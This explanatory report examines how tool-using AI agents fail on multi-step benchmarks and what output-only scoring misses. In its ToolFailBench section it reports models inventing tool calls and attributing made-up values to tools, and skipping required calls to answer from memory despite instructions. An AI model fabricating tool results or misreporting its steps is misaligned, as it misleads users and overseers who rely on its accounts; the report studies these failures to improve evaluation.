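# How tool-using AI agents fail in multi-step benchmarks, and what scoring only the output misses

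## What is a tool-using agent, and how do benchmarks with hundreds of tools test one?

A tool-using AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls outside programs, reads what they return and uses the results to choose its next step. A language model by itself only produces text, but tools let it look up a price, query a database, run code or send an email. A travel-planning agent may combine flight and hotel services with visa rules and a weather forecast to put together one itinerary. An office agent may read a customer database, find the relevant page in a manual and write to everyone whose ticket is overdue. Jobs like these take many calls, and later calls usually depend on the results of earlier ones.

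Researchers test agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for deciding whether a run succeeded. Most rules use output-only evaluation, which checks either the final answer or the end state, meaning whatever the run leaves behind in databases, files or accounts. This is inexpensive and lets the agent choose its own route. But a twenty-step run can include a bad step that never shows in the output, or shows only as a slightly wrong number that nobody questions.

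### The loop, the tool call and the harness

The harness is the software around the model. It sends the model the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. The model responds with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that names one tool and gives values for its parameters. The harness runs the call, adds the result to the model's input, and prompts the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the run hits a limit. The model executes nothing itself, and during a run it learns about the outside world only through text the harness passes to it. The trace is the ordered record of the calls, their parameters, their results and the final answer.

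Harnesses differ in ways that affect scores. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) builds its harness on a public OpenAI toolkit and adds handling for tool errors, for results too long for the model to take in whole, and for the growing history of the run. It also gives the agent a tool for declaring that it has finished. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sets stricter rules. At each step the agent must do exactly one of three things: search for tools, call a tool, or answer. The run ends after at most 100 turns.

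Every tool has a schema, a formal description of its parameters that gives their names, types and allowed values. A tool that looks up hotel prices might require a hotel identifier, an arrival date and a departure date. Software can check a call against the schema and reject one that has a city name in place of a date, but it cannot check that the date is the one the user meant. If the agent makes a schema-valid error, such as passing a well-formed date in the wrong month, the tool runs as usual and returns a normal-looking result with no warning.

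The schema comes with a description in ordinary language, which is often poor. *TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool whose whole description was "Get price (symbol)". Only calling the tool revealed that it handled at most 50 items per page and returned a currency and a timestamp along with the price.

Developers used to have to write a separate connection for each tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common standard for these connections. An MCP server is a program that provides a group of tools, such as all the operations of one calendar application. The harness requests a list of tools and their schemas from the server, passes typed values to the tool the model has chosen, and receives the result in a standard form. Any harness that supports MCP can use any MCP server, which gave benchmark builders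 access to hundreds of real tools. However, Li and colleagues found bugs and missing functions in many of the open-source servers they wanted, so they repaired some and wrote others themselves.

### A hotel booking with a quiet error

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to find a hotel in Boston for two nights, 12 to 14 June, report the cost in euros and save the stay to a calendar. The agent makes four tool calls.

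| Call | What the tool does | Values the agent passes | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds a hotel | Boston | One hotel, with its identifier |
| 2 | Gives the price of a stay | That hotel, 12 to 14 **May** | 240 dollars |
| 3 | Converts currency | 240 dollars, to euros | 216 euros, at a rate of 0.9 |
| 4 | Saves a calendar entry | That hotel, 12 to 14 June | Entry saved |

The June price is 310 dollars, or 279 euros. The agent reports 216, so the user will budget 63 euros too little. Nothing in the run raised an error, because the May dates are valid and the hotel has a price for them. The currency tool converted that price correctly, and the calendar entry is right.

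Whether output-only evaluation catches the wrong price depends on which output the evaluator checks and what it can compare that output with. An evaluator with the reference answer of 279 euros rejects the run. A person who doesn't know the true price has no reason to doubt 216 euros, which is believable for two nights in a hotel. Without the reference answer, an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's work, can accept it too. A script that checks the end state would find the correct dates in the calendar and pass the run.

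Suppose that the hotel also charges 310 dollars in May. The agent still asks about the wrong month, but it gets 310, converts that to 279 and reports the correct cost. Every check on the final answer and the end state passes, even if it uses the reference. A trace is faulty if at least one step is wrong, missing, unsupported or rule-breaking, whatever the result, so this trace is faulty even though the result is right. The agent succeeded by luck, and the same mistake will cost money for any hotel that charges more in summer. Language models can also sometimes solve a problem from what they already know, even after calling the wrong tools, as earlier studies cited by He and colleagues observed.

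Output-only evaluation also hides the cause of a failure, even when it scores the answer correctly. If the evaluator correctly marks 216 as wrong in the original run, the developer learns only that the task failed. The agent may have asked about the wrong month, picked a different hotel, converted the correct 310 dollars at a bad rate of about 0.70, or made up a number that no tool returned. Each of these needs a different fix. He and colleagues make this a central complaint about the older benchmarks, whose final scores mix up wrong tools, wrong order and wrong parameters with weaknesses in general reasoning. The trace shows that the dates in call 2 and call 4 disagree, so someone who reads the two lines side by side finds the cause in a few seconds.

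### From single calls to live servers

Early benchmarks checked the tool call itself. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) began by testing whether a model could write the correct call from a request and some function descriptions. That kind of test would have failed the hotel agent for the wrong dates in call 2, but it could not test a long chain of calls. A later version of BFCL added conversations over several turns, but they were still short, averaging 3.8 tool-calling turns by Li and colleagues' count.

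ToolBench, from 2023, collected thousands of web services from the marketplace RapidAPI and set tasks that needed several of them. Its two measures, a pass rate and a win rate, both concern the final answer. Collecting so broadly also lowered the quality of the tools. When He and colleagues returned to the same marketplace for TRAJECT-Bench, they found many services with unclear descriptions and some that did not run. They executed each candidate with different parameter values, threw out those that failed, removed duplicates and kept 1,228 tools in ten domains such as travel, finance and music. Each of their 5,670 queries comes with a reference trace, so the benchmark can score the steps as well as the answer.

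MCP then led to many benchmarks that use live servers. MCP-Universe has 231 tasks on 11 servers, and about nine tenths of them involve a single application. MCP-Bench uses 28 servers and LiveMCPBench uses 70, but each has only about a hundred tasks. The Tool Decathlon, or Toolathlon, tests agents on long office tasks. In one task, the agent must collect students' homework from email attachments, run each Python file, and enter a grade of 10 or 0 in the course software Canvas, counting only the latest submission from any student who sent several. Li and colleagues host Canvas, a mail server and a web shop in their own containers so that they can fill them with dozens of realistic accounts and reset them before each run. Other tasks use outside services such as Google Sheets and Notion.

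Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) aimed for scale instead. Their benchmark, *MCP-Atlas*, has 1,000 tasks that human experts wrote and verified. The prompts never name a server, tool or parameter, and 98.6% of the tasks need tools from at least two servers. Bandi and colleagues argue that agents should be tested on live servers because mock-ups leave out the rate limits, multi-page results and temporary faults that cause real agents trouble.

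PlanBench-XL uses simulated tools instead of live servers. Liu and colleagues had a language model propose tools for 56 types of retail data, such as a purchase status or a store name, and filled a database with invented records for the tools to use. They have full control over the resulting 1,665 tools, which they wouldn't have with live servers, so they can replace a tool the agent needs with one that fails and watch what the agent does. But model-generated retail tools are a narrow sample of what agents meet in practice, so the results are probably better evidence about how failures unfold than about how common they are.

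The table compares seven of these benchmarks. The numbers for TRAJECT-Bench, Toolathlon, MCP-Atlas and PlanBench-XL come from the teams that built them. The numbers for the other three come from comparisons by Bandi and colleagues and by Li and colleagues. A dash marks a value that neither comparison includes.

| Benchmark | Tools | Tasks | Tools shown per task | Typical steps | Real or simulated tools | Scoring |
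|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAJECT-Bench | 1,228 | 5,670 | All, one domain's, or 20 from a search | 3 to 10 or more calls | Real web services | Trace against a reference, and final answer |
| Toolathlon | 604 | 108 | About 70 (estimate) | About 20 turns | Real software, partly self-hosted | End state, by script |
| LiveMCPBench | 527 | 95 | – | 5.6 turns | Real MCP servers | LLM judge, overall grade |
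| MCP-Bench | 250 | 104 | – | – | Real MCP servers | LLM judge, overall grade |
| MCP-Universe | 133 | 231 | – | 7.5 turns | Real MCP servers | Programs, some using live data |
| MCP-Atlas | 220 | 1,000 | 6 to 37, mean 15.2 | 9.8 reference steps | Real MCP servers | Final answer, LLM judge on each claim |
| PlanBench-XL | 1,665 | 327 | None at first, then up to 30 per search | About 25 turns | Simulated | Final answer |

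The figures in the steps column are not directly comparable, because the teams count different things and one turn can contain several calls. The figures for LiveMCPBench and MCP-Universe are the turns taken by one model, Claude 4 Sonnet, which took 26.8 turns on Toolathlon. For MCP-Atlas, the mean of 9.8 refers to a reference solution. That is hard to reconcile with the public leaderboard of Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, which lists 3 to 6 tool calls per task. By either figure, an MCP-Atlas task is much shorter than a Toolathlon one.

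### How many tools the agent sees

The total number of tools advertised in a benchmark paper is easy to misread because it counts the whole collection. The agent working on a given task sees only part of that collection, often a small part.

MCP-Atlas has 220 tools and shows the agent an average of 15 per task. About four are needed, and the other eleven are distractors that resemble the needed tools but have no part in the solution. Toolathlon has 604 tools on 32 servers. For each task, Li and colleagues connect only the servers it needs, always fewer than ten, and load every tool on them. Servers average about 19 tools each, so a task that needs three or four servers of average size gives the agent roughly 57 to 76 tools. The extra tools come from the same applications as the needed ones and weren't chosen to confuse the agent, though they may well do so.

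TRAJECT-Bench varies which tools the agent gets. The agent receives all 1,228 tools, only those in the right domain (about 120 on average), or 20 that a search program picks by comparing the query with the tool descriptions. In PlanBench-XL, the agent starts with none of the tools and has to search for them by describing the information it has or wants. Each search returns at most 30 tools, which stay available for the rest of the run.

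An agent that is shown 15 tools has to tell a few similar ones apart. If it has to search for tools instead, it must first realise that a certain kind of tool should exist, and it can't use any tool the search misses. A drop in performance from one benchmark to another is therefore weak evidence about the effect of adding more tools, because the search, longer tasks or stricter scoring may have caused it.

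### What counts as a pass

Toolathlon and MCP-Atlas, the two benchmarks with the most closely followed scores, represent the two kinds of output-only evaluation. Toolathlon scores the end state with a hand-written script for each task, which compares the grades in Canvas or the rows in a spreadsheet with the correct ones. If the correct result changes from day to day, as with a company's current shareholders, the script looks up the latest one. Li and colleagues prefer scripts to LLM judges because the same end state always gets the same score.

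MCP-Atlas scores the final answer. The task writers break the correct answer into separate factual claims, 4.7 on average, and an LLM judge gives each claim 1, 0.5 or 0 points. The mean of these points is the coverage, and a run passes if coverage reaches 0.75. In a five-claim example from Scale AI, the user asks for the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman on advertising controls, and the start date and locality of their own company's most engaging ad campaign. One model, GLM 4.5, found the paper but looked for the campaign in a store of data about construction firms instead of the Notion database that contained it. Its answer covered two of the five claims, so its coverage was 0.4 and the run failed.

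Partial credit is reasonable for long answers, but the threshold means that an answer can pass MCP-Atlas when most of it, but not all, is right. Suppose the hotel task had four claims: the name of the hotel, the number of nights, the dates and the cost. An answer that gets only the cost wrong, giving it as 216 euros, would score 0.75 and pass, even though the judge has the right price and marks that claim as false.

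Neither benchmark uses the trace to decide whether a run passes. Bandi and colleagues keep a reference trace for every task to check that the task can be solved and to diagnose failures. They leave it out of the score so that an agent that takes a different but valid route gets full credit. Liu and colleagues also score the final answer, with one small exception. Their software checks that the answer is backed by the right type of data from a valid tool call, so that an agent cannot just guess.

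### The scores in late 2026

Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, leads MCP-Atlas, passing 88.1% of tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 follows with 87.2%. Scale AI gives a margin of error of about two points either way, so the order of the two could easily be chance. The best score in the paper by Bandi and colleagues was 82.2%, for the first Muse Spark.

The benchmark has changed along with the agents. In April 2026, Scale AI replaced the judge, added retries for temporary tool errors, and replaced the 20-turn limit with a budget of 100 tool calls. Claude Opus 4.5 led the old leaderboard with 62.3% and scores 69.8% on the new one. Its reasoning setting may also have differed, but most of the gain probably comes from the benchmark changes.

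Scores on Toolathlon have risen further. When the benchmark appeared in October 2025, Claude 4.5 Sonnet led with 38.6%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, reports 80.6% on Toolathlon-Verified, a June 2026 revision for which people rechecked the prompts, reference results and checking scripts. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. Claude Opus 4.8 leads on the original with 59.9%, according to the score collection LLM Stats, and has 76.2% on the official leaderboard for the revised version. This 16-point gap suggests that some of the earlier failures came from faults in the tasks or their checkers, although differences in settings could account for part of it.

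The harness also affects the score here. Anthropic measured 79.9% for Opus 4.8 on its own harness, 3.7 points above the model's leaderboard score. It attributes the gap to runs in which the official harness produced no trace, 11 out of 324 for this model. The leaderboard counts these runs as failures, which is defensible, but they are hardly failures of the agent.

An agent may also succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next, so a single percentage doesn't show how consistently it succeeds. Researchers therefore run each task several times and report more than one number. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt. Pass@k is the share of tasks that the agent solves in at least one of k attempts, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the share that it solves in all k. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success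 in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance that all k succeed is p^k. As k increases, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. Pass@k suits work in which somebody can check the results and keep the good one, while pass^k is the relevant measure for an agent that works unattended, such as one that books hotels.

Claude Opus 5 made three attempts at each of Toolathlon's 108 tasks:

| Measure | Score | Number of tasks or runs |
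|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 80.6% | 261 of 324 runs |
| Pass@3 | 87.0% | 94 of 108 tasks |
| Pass^3 | 73.1% | 79 of 108 tasks |

The agent solved 79 tasks on all three attempts, nine on two, six on one and 14 on none. Most tasks were therefore either within its reach or beyond it, which is why pass@3 and pass^3 are much closer together than they would be if every task were equally hard. With an 80.6% chance of success on every attempt, pass@3 would be above 99% and pass^3 about 52%. On the 15 tasks with mixed results, the agent had the same prompt and starting data each time, but reached a correct end state on some attempts and a wrong one on others. The difference arose somewhere in its steps, which the checking scripts do not examine. A run that made mistakes along the way but still reached the correct end state would therefore be among the 261 successes.

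## Why do agents choose the wrong tool?

In the invented hotel booking, the agent picked the right four tools but gave one of them the wrong month. It could also have failed earlier by choosing the wrong tool. An agent could make five mistakes of this kind in the same booking.

| Error | What the hotel agent might do | What the trace contains |
|---|---|---|
| Similar but wrong tool | Look up the average price in the district, not the price of the hotel | A normal call and a believable number |
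| Tool that does not exist | Call a "price in euros" tool that no server offers | An error message |
| Needed tool never called | Convert the dollars at a remembered exchange rate | Nothing where the call should be |
| Unneeded call | Fetch the weather in Boston | One call too many |
| Right tool never offered | Make do with another tool, because the search step did not return the price tool | Whatever the agent did instead |

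If the search step never returns the price tool, the model can't choose it. But a trace that lists only the calls, and not the tools available, makes the search failure look like a bad choice by the model.

### Plain and indirect requests

TRAJECT-Bench pairs each request with a reference trace, so it can score the choice of tools separately from the answer. In its parallel tasks, no call needs the result of another. A language model assembled sets of three to more than ten tools for ordinary purposes, such as finding accommodation, and wrote matching requests. In the chained tasks, each call passes a value to the next. For example, one chain finds a song's web address, uses it to get the track's details, and then uses the track number to download the lyrics. To build the chains, He and colleagues drew a graph linking each tool to the tools that can use its output, wrote the sequences by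 hand, and had a language model fill in the details.

Each parallel task comes in two wordings, one plain and one indirect, with the same reference trace. In one pair, the plain request asks for hotel reviews from Priceline, the languages that Booking.com supports and a list of cities for comparing the cost of living. Instead of naming the two sites, the indirect request asks for guest feedback from "a major U.S. hotel aggregator" and the languages of "the leading global booking portal". The paper lists 2,000 tasks in each wording and 1,870 chained tasks, which add up to 5,870, but it gives the total as 5,670.

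Exact match, the strictest measure, is 1 if the names of the chosen tools are exactly those in the reference trace, and 0 otherwise. Inclusion is the share of the reference tools that the model chose. If a task needs five tools and the model picks four of them, it scores 0 on exact match and 0.8 on inclusion. If it picks all five and adds a sixth, it scores 0 on exact match and 1 on inclusion. Parameter match compares the values in the calls with the reference values. For answer accuracy, an LLM judge compares the final answer with a reference answer.

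In the main test, the model receives the request and all the tools for one domain, from 70 for email to 258 for finance. It then writes all its calls at once. This tests how well the model plans its calls, but it can't read a result and adjust its later calls as an agent would. All the models in the table date from 2025.

| Model | Exact match, plain | Exact match, indirect | Exact match, chained | Inclusion, indirect | Answer accuracy, indirect |
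|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 0.846 | 0.445 | 0.819 | 0.668 | 0.517 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.851 | 0.442 | 0.807 | 0.652 | 0.498 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.833 | 0.439 | 0.825 | 0.669 | 0.458 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.815 | 0.321 | 0.821 | 0.666 | 0.448 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.817 | 0.155 | 0.693 | 0.589 | 0.380 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0.676 | 0.135 | 0.583 | 0.554 | 0.246 |

Indirect wording roughly halves exact match for the best models. GPT-5 mini does almost as well as they do on plain requests, but loses four fifths of its score when the wording is indirect. Every model still picks more than half of the needed tools, so models usually fail by choosing a set that is only partly right. Parameter match drops much less, from 0.839 to 0.794 for Claude 4. Claude 4's parameter match is higher than its inclusion, so parameter match presumably covers only calls to the right tool. Indirect wording therefore mostly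 harms the choice of tool. Asking the models to think step by step didn't help, probably because nearly all of them do so anyway.

The chained tasks are only a little harder than the parallel ones, perhaps because of how they are worded. Some chains are so artificial that a request for them more or less has to spell out the steps. One goes from a resource on diversity to a speaker, a TED talk, a slang dictionary, a Turkish dictionary, back to the slang dictionary, and on to more resources.

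Exact match also falls as tasks need more tools, most steeply between three and five. He and colleagues conclude that the step from short to medium-length traces is the main bottleneck. But a constant risk of error per tool would produce a similar curve. If a model chose each tool correctly with probability 0.8, independently of the others, its exact match would be 0.51 with three tools, 0.33 with five and 0.21 with seven. The drop is largest between three and five even though the risk per tool stays the same. A constant risk does not explain the results for o4-mini and Kimi K2, whose scores collapse beyond seven tools.

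### When a mismatch is not a mistake

The benchmark itself causes some of the drop in scores on indirect requests. One request in TRAJECT-Bench refers to "a major U.S. hotel aggregator", which describes Hotels.com about as well as Priceline. The benchmark has tools for both, but the reference trace uses Priceline, so a model that chooses Hotels.com scores 0 on exact match. That choice might even serve the user better, because the Priceline call in the reference trace returned an error instead of reviews, and the reference answer passes that error on to the user.

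For all six models in the table, answer accuracy is higher than exact match on both plain and indirect requests. If the judge marks each answer either right or wrong, the difference between the two scores is the minimum share of tasks where the model reached the right answer with a different set of tools from the expected one. For GPT-5 mini on indirect requests, that minimum is 22.5% (0.380 − 0.155).

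Some of these successes may not have been lucky. Another tool may have supplied the same information, or the model may have made one harmless extra call, and the trace could still be sound in either case. It would not be sound if the model answered from memory or passed only because the judge was lenient. The scores alone cannot show which of these explanations applies.

Exact match can also be higher than answer accuracy. When Claude 4 ran in a loop on the indirect requests with all the domain's tools, exact match was 0.463 and answer accuracy was 0.418. So in at least 4.5% of tasks, the model used exactly the right tool names but still gave a wrong answer. Exact match does not measure the values in the calls or what the model does with the results, so a faulty trace can still get a perfect score.

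### Tools that look alike

He and colleagues print failed runs that show how agents choose the wrong tool. One request was for a list of hotel amenity codes, petrol prices by US state and Airbnb stays near a point in Miami. The model took the amenities from Airbnb's tool when it needed Priceline's, perhaps because Airbnb was also named in the request. Another request was for the current weather, a short-term forecast and "a quick read on recent air pollution". The model called the tool for current pollution, but the reference trace uses the same provider's tool for past pollution. This is weaker evidence of confusion, because many people would have made the same choice.

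Models also choose tools by their descriptions and overlook their parameters. Asked for airports in France, one model called a tool that takes no parameters and returns a file of airports worldwide, although the reference tool accepts a country. In another case, the user wanted to stay "somewhere that past guests have loved". The right call was a hotel search sorted by review score, but the model searched Priceline's list of locations for Vancouver. The user had said what they wanted, but the model needed to check the parameters to see which tool could provide it. He et al. found that Kimi K2 made this kind of mistake much less often, and they credit its training on tool use.

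These examples do not show how common such errors are. Newer and larger tests suggest that look-alike tools alone cause fewer failures than the examples imply. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) ran 24 models, from very small ones to large 2026 models such as Qwen3.7-Max, on 750 tasks built from 121 MCP servers. Each run offered the needed tools and distractors, half of which had the same name as a needed tool but were on another server. The models called the right tool on the wrong server in only 0.2% of runs.

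Tasks built around a single look-alike tool were among the easiest in the benchmark. On average, the 24 models solved about 40% of them on all three attempts, against about 14% of tasks that combine several steps with a choice between servers. Task length mattered more, with success falling from 39% for tasks involving one or two tools to 23% for three or four and 13% for five or more. The look-alike tasks tend to be short, which must account for some of their ease. The scoring is fairer to alternative routes than exact match, because it checks the trace for required effects and accepts any tool on a list of equivalents. The 0.2% figure covers only one narrow kind of confusion, and would not include a model that picked a tool for current pollution over one for past pollution.

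In *TOOLMATH*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) test the effect of the catalogue more directly. They turned the worked solutions of 7,699 competition maths problems into 12,369 small programs, each a tool with a description and a schema. For any problem, they can show a model only the needed tools, add between 5 and 50 distractors of varying similarity, or remove the needed tools and leave only distractors.

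Adding unneeded tools as distractors made little difference to GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. With only the needed tools, it solved 88% of two-step problems and 72% of five-step ones. With 50 of the most similar distractors added, it solved 88% and 68%. Choi and colleagues find that similar distractors do more harm on long problems, but the number of steps matters most throughout.

Removing the needed tools had a larger effect, and behavior varied widely between models. The table uses five distractors from the same branch of mathematics.

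| Model | Accuracy, needed tools and distractors | Accuracy, distractors only | Problems with a tool call, needed tools and distractors | Problems with a tool call, distractors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 67.8% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 5.1% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 55.3% | 49.8% | 86.2% | 67.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.6% | 8.1% | 86.4% | 92.9% |

When the useful tools were removed, Claude 4.6 largely stopped calling tools and solved the problems by itself, while Llama 3 8B called tools even more often. The stronger models hardly need tools for these problems, so their near-perfect scores are little evidence of how well they choose them. A model can do arithmetic without a tool, but it needs one to look up the price of a hotel. Choi and colleagues also made a harder set of 329 problems with tools written by people, and accuracy on that set fell far more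 when the needed tools were removed.

Their traces also show that a seemingly wrong tool can work. Qwen2.5 7B had to compute 2a + 3b for two complex numbers but had no tool for complex arithmetic. It wrote the numbers as two-dimensional vectors, added them with a vector tool and got the right answer. A comparison of tool names would have counted this as a failure.

### Tools that the search never offers

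A catalogue of a thousand tools can be too long to show the model at every step, so many systems search it first. In the standard method, tool retrieval, an embedding model converts each tool's description in advance into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When a request arrives, the same embedding model converts it into a vector q, and the program compares q with each tool's vector t, usually by the cosine of the angle between them, q·t / (|q||t|). The program then shows the agent only the highest-scoring tools, 20 in TRAJECT-Bench, so the agent cannot choose a tool ranked below them.

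Searching for tools by their descriptions works well when the request and the description use similar words. On plain requests, the three search programs that He and colleagues tried found 91% to 95% of the needed tools when they searched only the right domain, and Claude 4 did about as well with the tools they found as with every tool in the domain. On indirect requests, the programs found about 58% of the needed tools within the right domain, and 46% to 48% when they searched all 1,228 tools. An indirect request such as "somewhere that past guests have loved" shares few words with the description of a hotel search tool.

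Exact match then drops to between 1% and 3% for Claude 4. The search finds half the tools, but a task needs all of its tools. If a search finds each tool with probability 0.58, independently of the others, it finds every tool for 20% of three-tool tasks and 7% of five-tool tasks.

Searching again at each step largely fixes this. He and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 in a loop in which the model states a thought, makes a call and reads the result. They compared searching once, on the user's request, with searching before every thought and call. The table gives the results for Claude 4 on indirect requests.

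| What Claude 4 could see | Loop? | Exact match | Inclusion | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools of the domain | No | 0.445 | 0.668 | 0.517 |
| 20 tools of the domain, from one search | No | 0.028 | 0.420 | 0.241 |
| All tools of the domain | Yes | 0.463 | 0.670 | 0.418 |
| Tools from one search | Yes | 0.031 | 0.424 | 0.139 |
| Tools from a new search at each step | Yes | 0.472 | 0.703 | 0.438 |

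The loop alone barely changes exact match when the search runs only once (0.031 against 0.028). With a new search at each step, exact match rises to 0.472, slightly above the score when the model can see the whole domain. A likely reason is that the model's thoughts and the results it has already seen describe what it needs next in words closer to the tool descriptions than those in the user's request. For Claude 3.7, the same change raised exact match from 0.093 to 0.296. Even with a new search at each step, more than half of the indirect requests don't get an exact match.

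A more recent comparison confirms that finding some of the tools is much easier than finding all of them. Zhang (2026), in *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*, measured completeness, the share of requests for which every needed tool is among the top results. On 7,961 requests from an existing collection, five search methods put the needed tool in the top ten for 58% to 67% of one-tool requests, but found the complete set for only 8% to 17% of requests that need four or more tools. Most requests in the collection need just one tool, so an average over all of them hides how often the methods fail when a request needs several.

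Zhang then tried six approaches on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps in which a request typically needs six of 456 tools. Searches that had no training on AppWorld and made at most one language model call per request found all the needed tools less than 10% of the time, even when they could return 16 tools. COLT, a search program trained on 90 labelled AppWorld requests, found them all for 33% of requests and needed no language model at search time. AnyTool, which uses language models to choose apps and then individual tools within them, found them all for 30%, but typically took 31 model calls and five minutes per request.

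COLT and AnyTool miss different tools. COLT ranked 58% of the tools it missed between 17th and 50th place, so a longer list would recover many of them. AnyTool usually found the tool that the request describes but stopped before finding the tools that supply that tool's inputs. A request to do something in an app seldom mentions logging in, so a search based on the request has little information for finding the login tool.

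Zhang tested the effect of missing tools by giving an agent based on DeepSeek V3.2 the top 16 tools from COLT on 60 tasks. The agent solved all 21 tasks for which the set included every tool it needed, but only 2 of the other 39. When Zhang gave it exactly the needed tools for those 39 tasks, it solved 26. The missing tools therefore explain more of the failures than the difficulty of the tasks does.

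Developers can avoid the search by showing the model every tool. Zhang puts the full AppWorld catalogue at about 65,000 tokens, which DeepSeek V3.2 can take in but must reread on every call. With larger catalogues the search is harder to avoid, and it makes current models much less accurate. When Kamiński and colleagues hid the needed tools in a catalogue of 1,168, accuracy fell by 16 to 23 points.

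### Calls to tools that are not there

An agent may try to call a tool it hasn't been given. In Zhang's test, the agent did this in 30 of the 60 runs with COLT's selection, compared with 8 of the 60 runs with exactly the tools it needed. AppWorld does have such tools, so the agent wasn't necessarily making up names, but it had no access to them and each attempt returned an error. The runs with COLT's selection also took more steps, with a median of 32 compared with 19.

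Choi and colleagues use "tool hallucination" to mean calling a tool that is not on the list given to the model. When they sorted failed maths runs by type of error, they separated this from choosing an existing but unsuitable tool. The distinction matters in practice because the harness can immediately reject a call to an invented tool, which has no program to run, while an unsuitable tool still runs and returns something.

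Some models invent the whole tool call. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) describes two small models, GLM-4 9B and Mistral 7B, that made no proper tool call on any task that required one. Several of their answers still attributed a plausible value to a named tool. The software that reads Mistral 7B's output may have missed some real calls, so GLM-4 9B is the clearer case. When a model invents a call this way, the harness has nothing to reject, and only the trace shows that no tool ran.

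### Needed calls left out and needless calls made

ToolFailBench tests whether a model recognises when it needs a tool. It has 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate, with nine tools per field. In 750 of them, the user asks for a specific value, such as a share price. The tool returns an invented value that differs from what the model probably remembers, so that an answer from memory can be detected. The other 250 are control tasks, such as explaining how a ratio works, which the model should answer without a tool.

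Soni sorts the failures under four labels. In a tool-skip, the model doesn't make a call that the task requires. In a result-ignore, it calls the tool but doesn't use the result in its answer. In an output-fabrication, it adds made-up data to its answer. Unnecessary tool use is a call on a control task. A fixed set of rules and two LLM judges each label every run, and the majority decides. The table shows six of the 19 models in the main ranking. The first four columns of figures cover the tasks that need a tool, and the last two cover the control tasks.

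| Model | Clean tool use | Tool-skip | Result-ignore | Output-fabrication | Unnecessary tool use | Correct on control tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 97.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 79.0% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 98.0% |
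| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% | 0.0% |

Grok 4.3 has the highest rate of clean use, at 86.33%. On tasks that require a tool, skipping the tool is the most common failure for 18 of the 19 models, all except Llama 3.1 8B. The models skipped tools even though they were instructed not to answer such questions from memory.

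However, the label covers more than its name suggests, because both judges were instructed to apply it also when the model called a tool other than the expected one. The two judges can outvote the rules, so the figures mix missing calls with wrong choices, and the true rate of missing calls may be lower. The test is also a single exchange in which the model has one chance to call a tool before it must answer. An agent in a longer run could notice the missing call and go back.

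Needless calls depend heavily on the model. Seventeen of the 19 models made them on at most 1.6% of the control tasks, while the two Llama 3.1 models called tools almost indiscriminately. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B are nearly the same size and both date from 2024, yet they are 89 points apart on the control tasks. Size therefore can't explain the gap, and Soni points to differences in training. The newer models in the ranking do not call tools indiscriminately.

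ToolFailBench may make the decision look easier than it is, because each task either clearly needs a tool or clearly doesn't. Longer tasks mix the two. In tests by He and colleagues, models added needless calls even to requests that did need tools: asked about hotels and airports in Zurich and Geneva, one fetched every airport code in the world, and another consulted the Swiss railways. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compares models' judgments about whether a subtask needs a tool with whether they then call one. In tasks that rely on outside tools, nearly all the errors were omissions, and most occurred when models acted rather than when they judged the need. In tasks that mix subtasks with and without tools, many models overestimated how often they needed one, but their mistakes in calling tools were split about evenly between missing and needless calls.

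## How do wrong parameters arise, and what does one wrong value do to the answer?

The hotel agent's May dates were wrong but schema-valid, so the price tool ran as usual. If the agent had left out the arrival date, the tool would have rejected the call and returned an error message. Only the rejected call would give the agent a reason to recheck its parameters. Scores such as parameter match in TRAJECT-Bench do not distinguish between these two kinds of error.

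### Errors that the tool rejects and errors that it runs

In *ToolScan*, Kokane, Zhu and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to sort these mistakes. They tested 13 models on 150 requests about films, patents, travel and other subjects, and counted seven kinds of error. Three of the seven concern parameters: wrong names, wrong types and wrong values. The table adds the hotel booking to their examples.

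| Request | Correct value | What the model wrote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horror films from 1970 to 2020 | startyear = 1970 | releasestart = 1970 | Rejected, no such parameter |
| Is business.com available? | availableonly = True | availableonly = "True" | Rejected, text in place of a true/false value |
| Jokes about food | category = food | category = workplace | Runs, returns office jokes |
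| Hotel price for 12 to 14 June | June dates | May dates | Runs, returns the May price |

Kokane and colleagues also count a missing required value as a wrong value, although a tool would reject that call, so their scores for wrong values mix errors a tool would reject with errors it would accept. By their count, 94% of GPT-4's calls had no wrong value, compared with 21% of Mistral 7B's. Several models also skipped optional parameters, such as a sort order or a limit on the number of results. The tool then runs with its default, so the omission is a schema-valid error.

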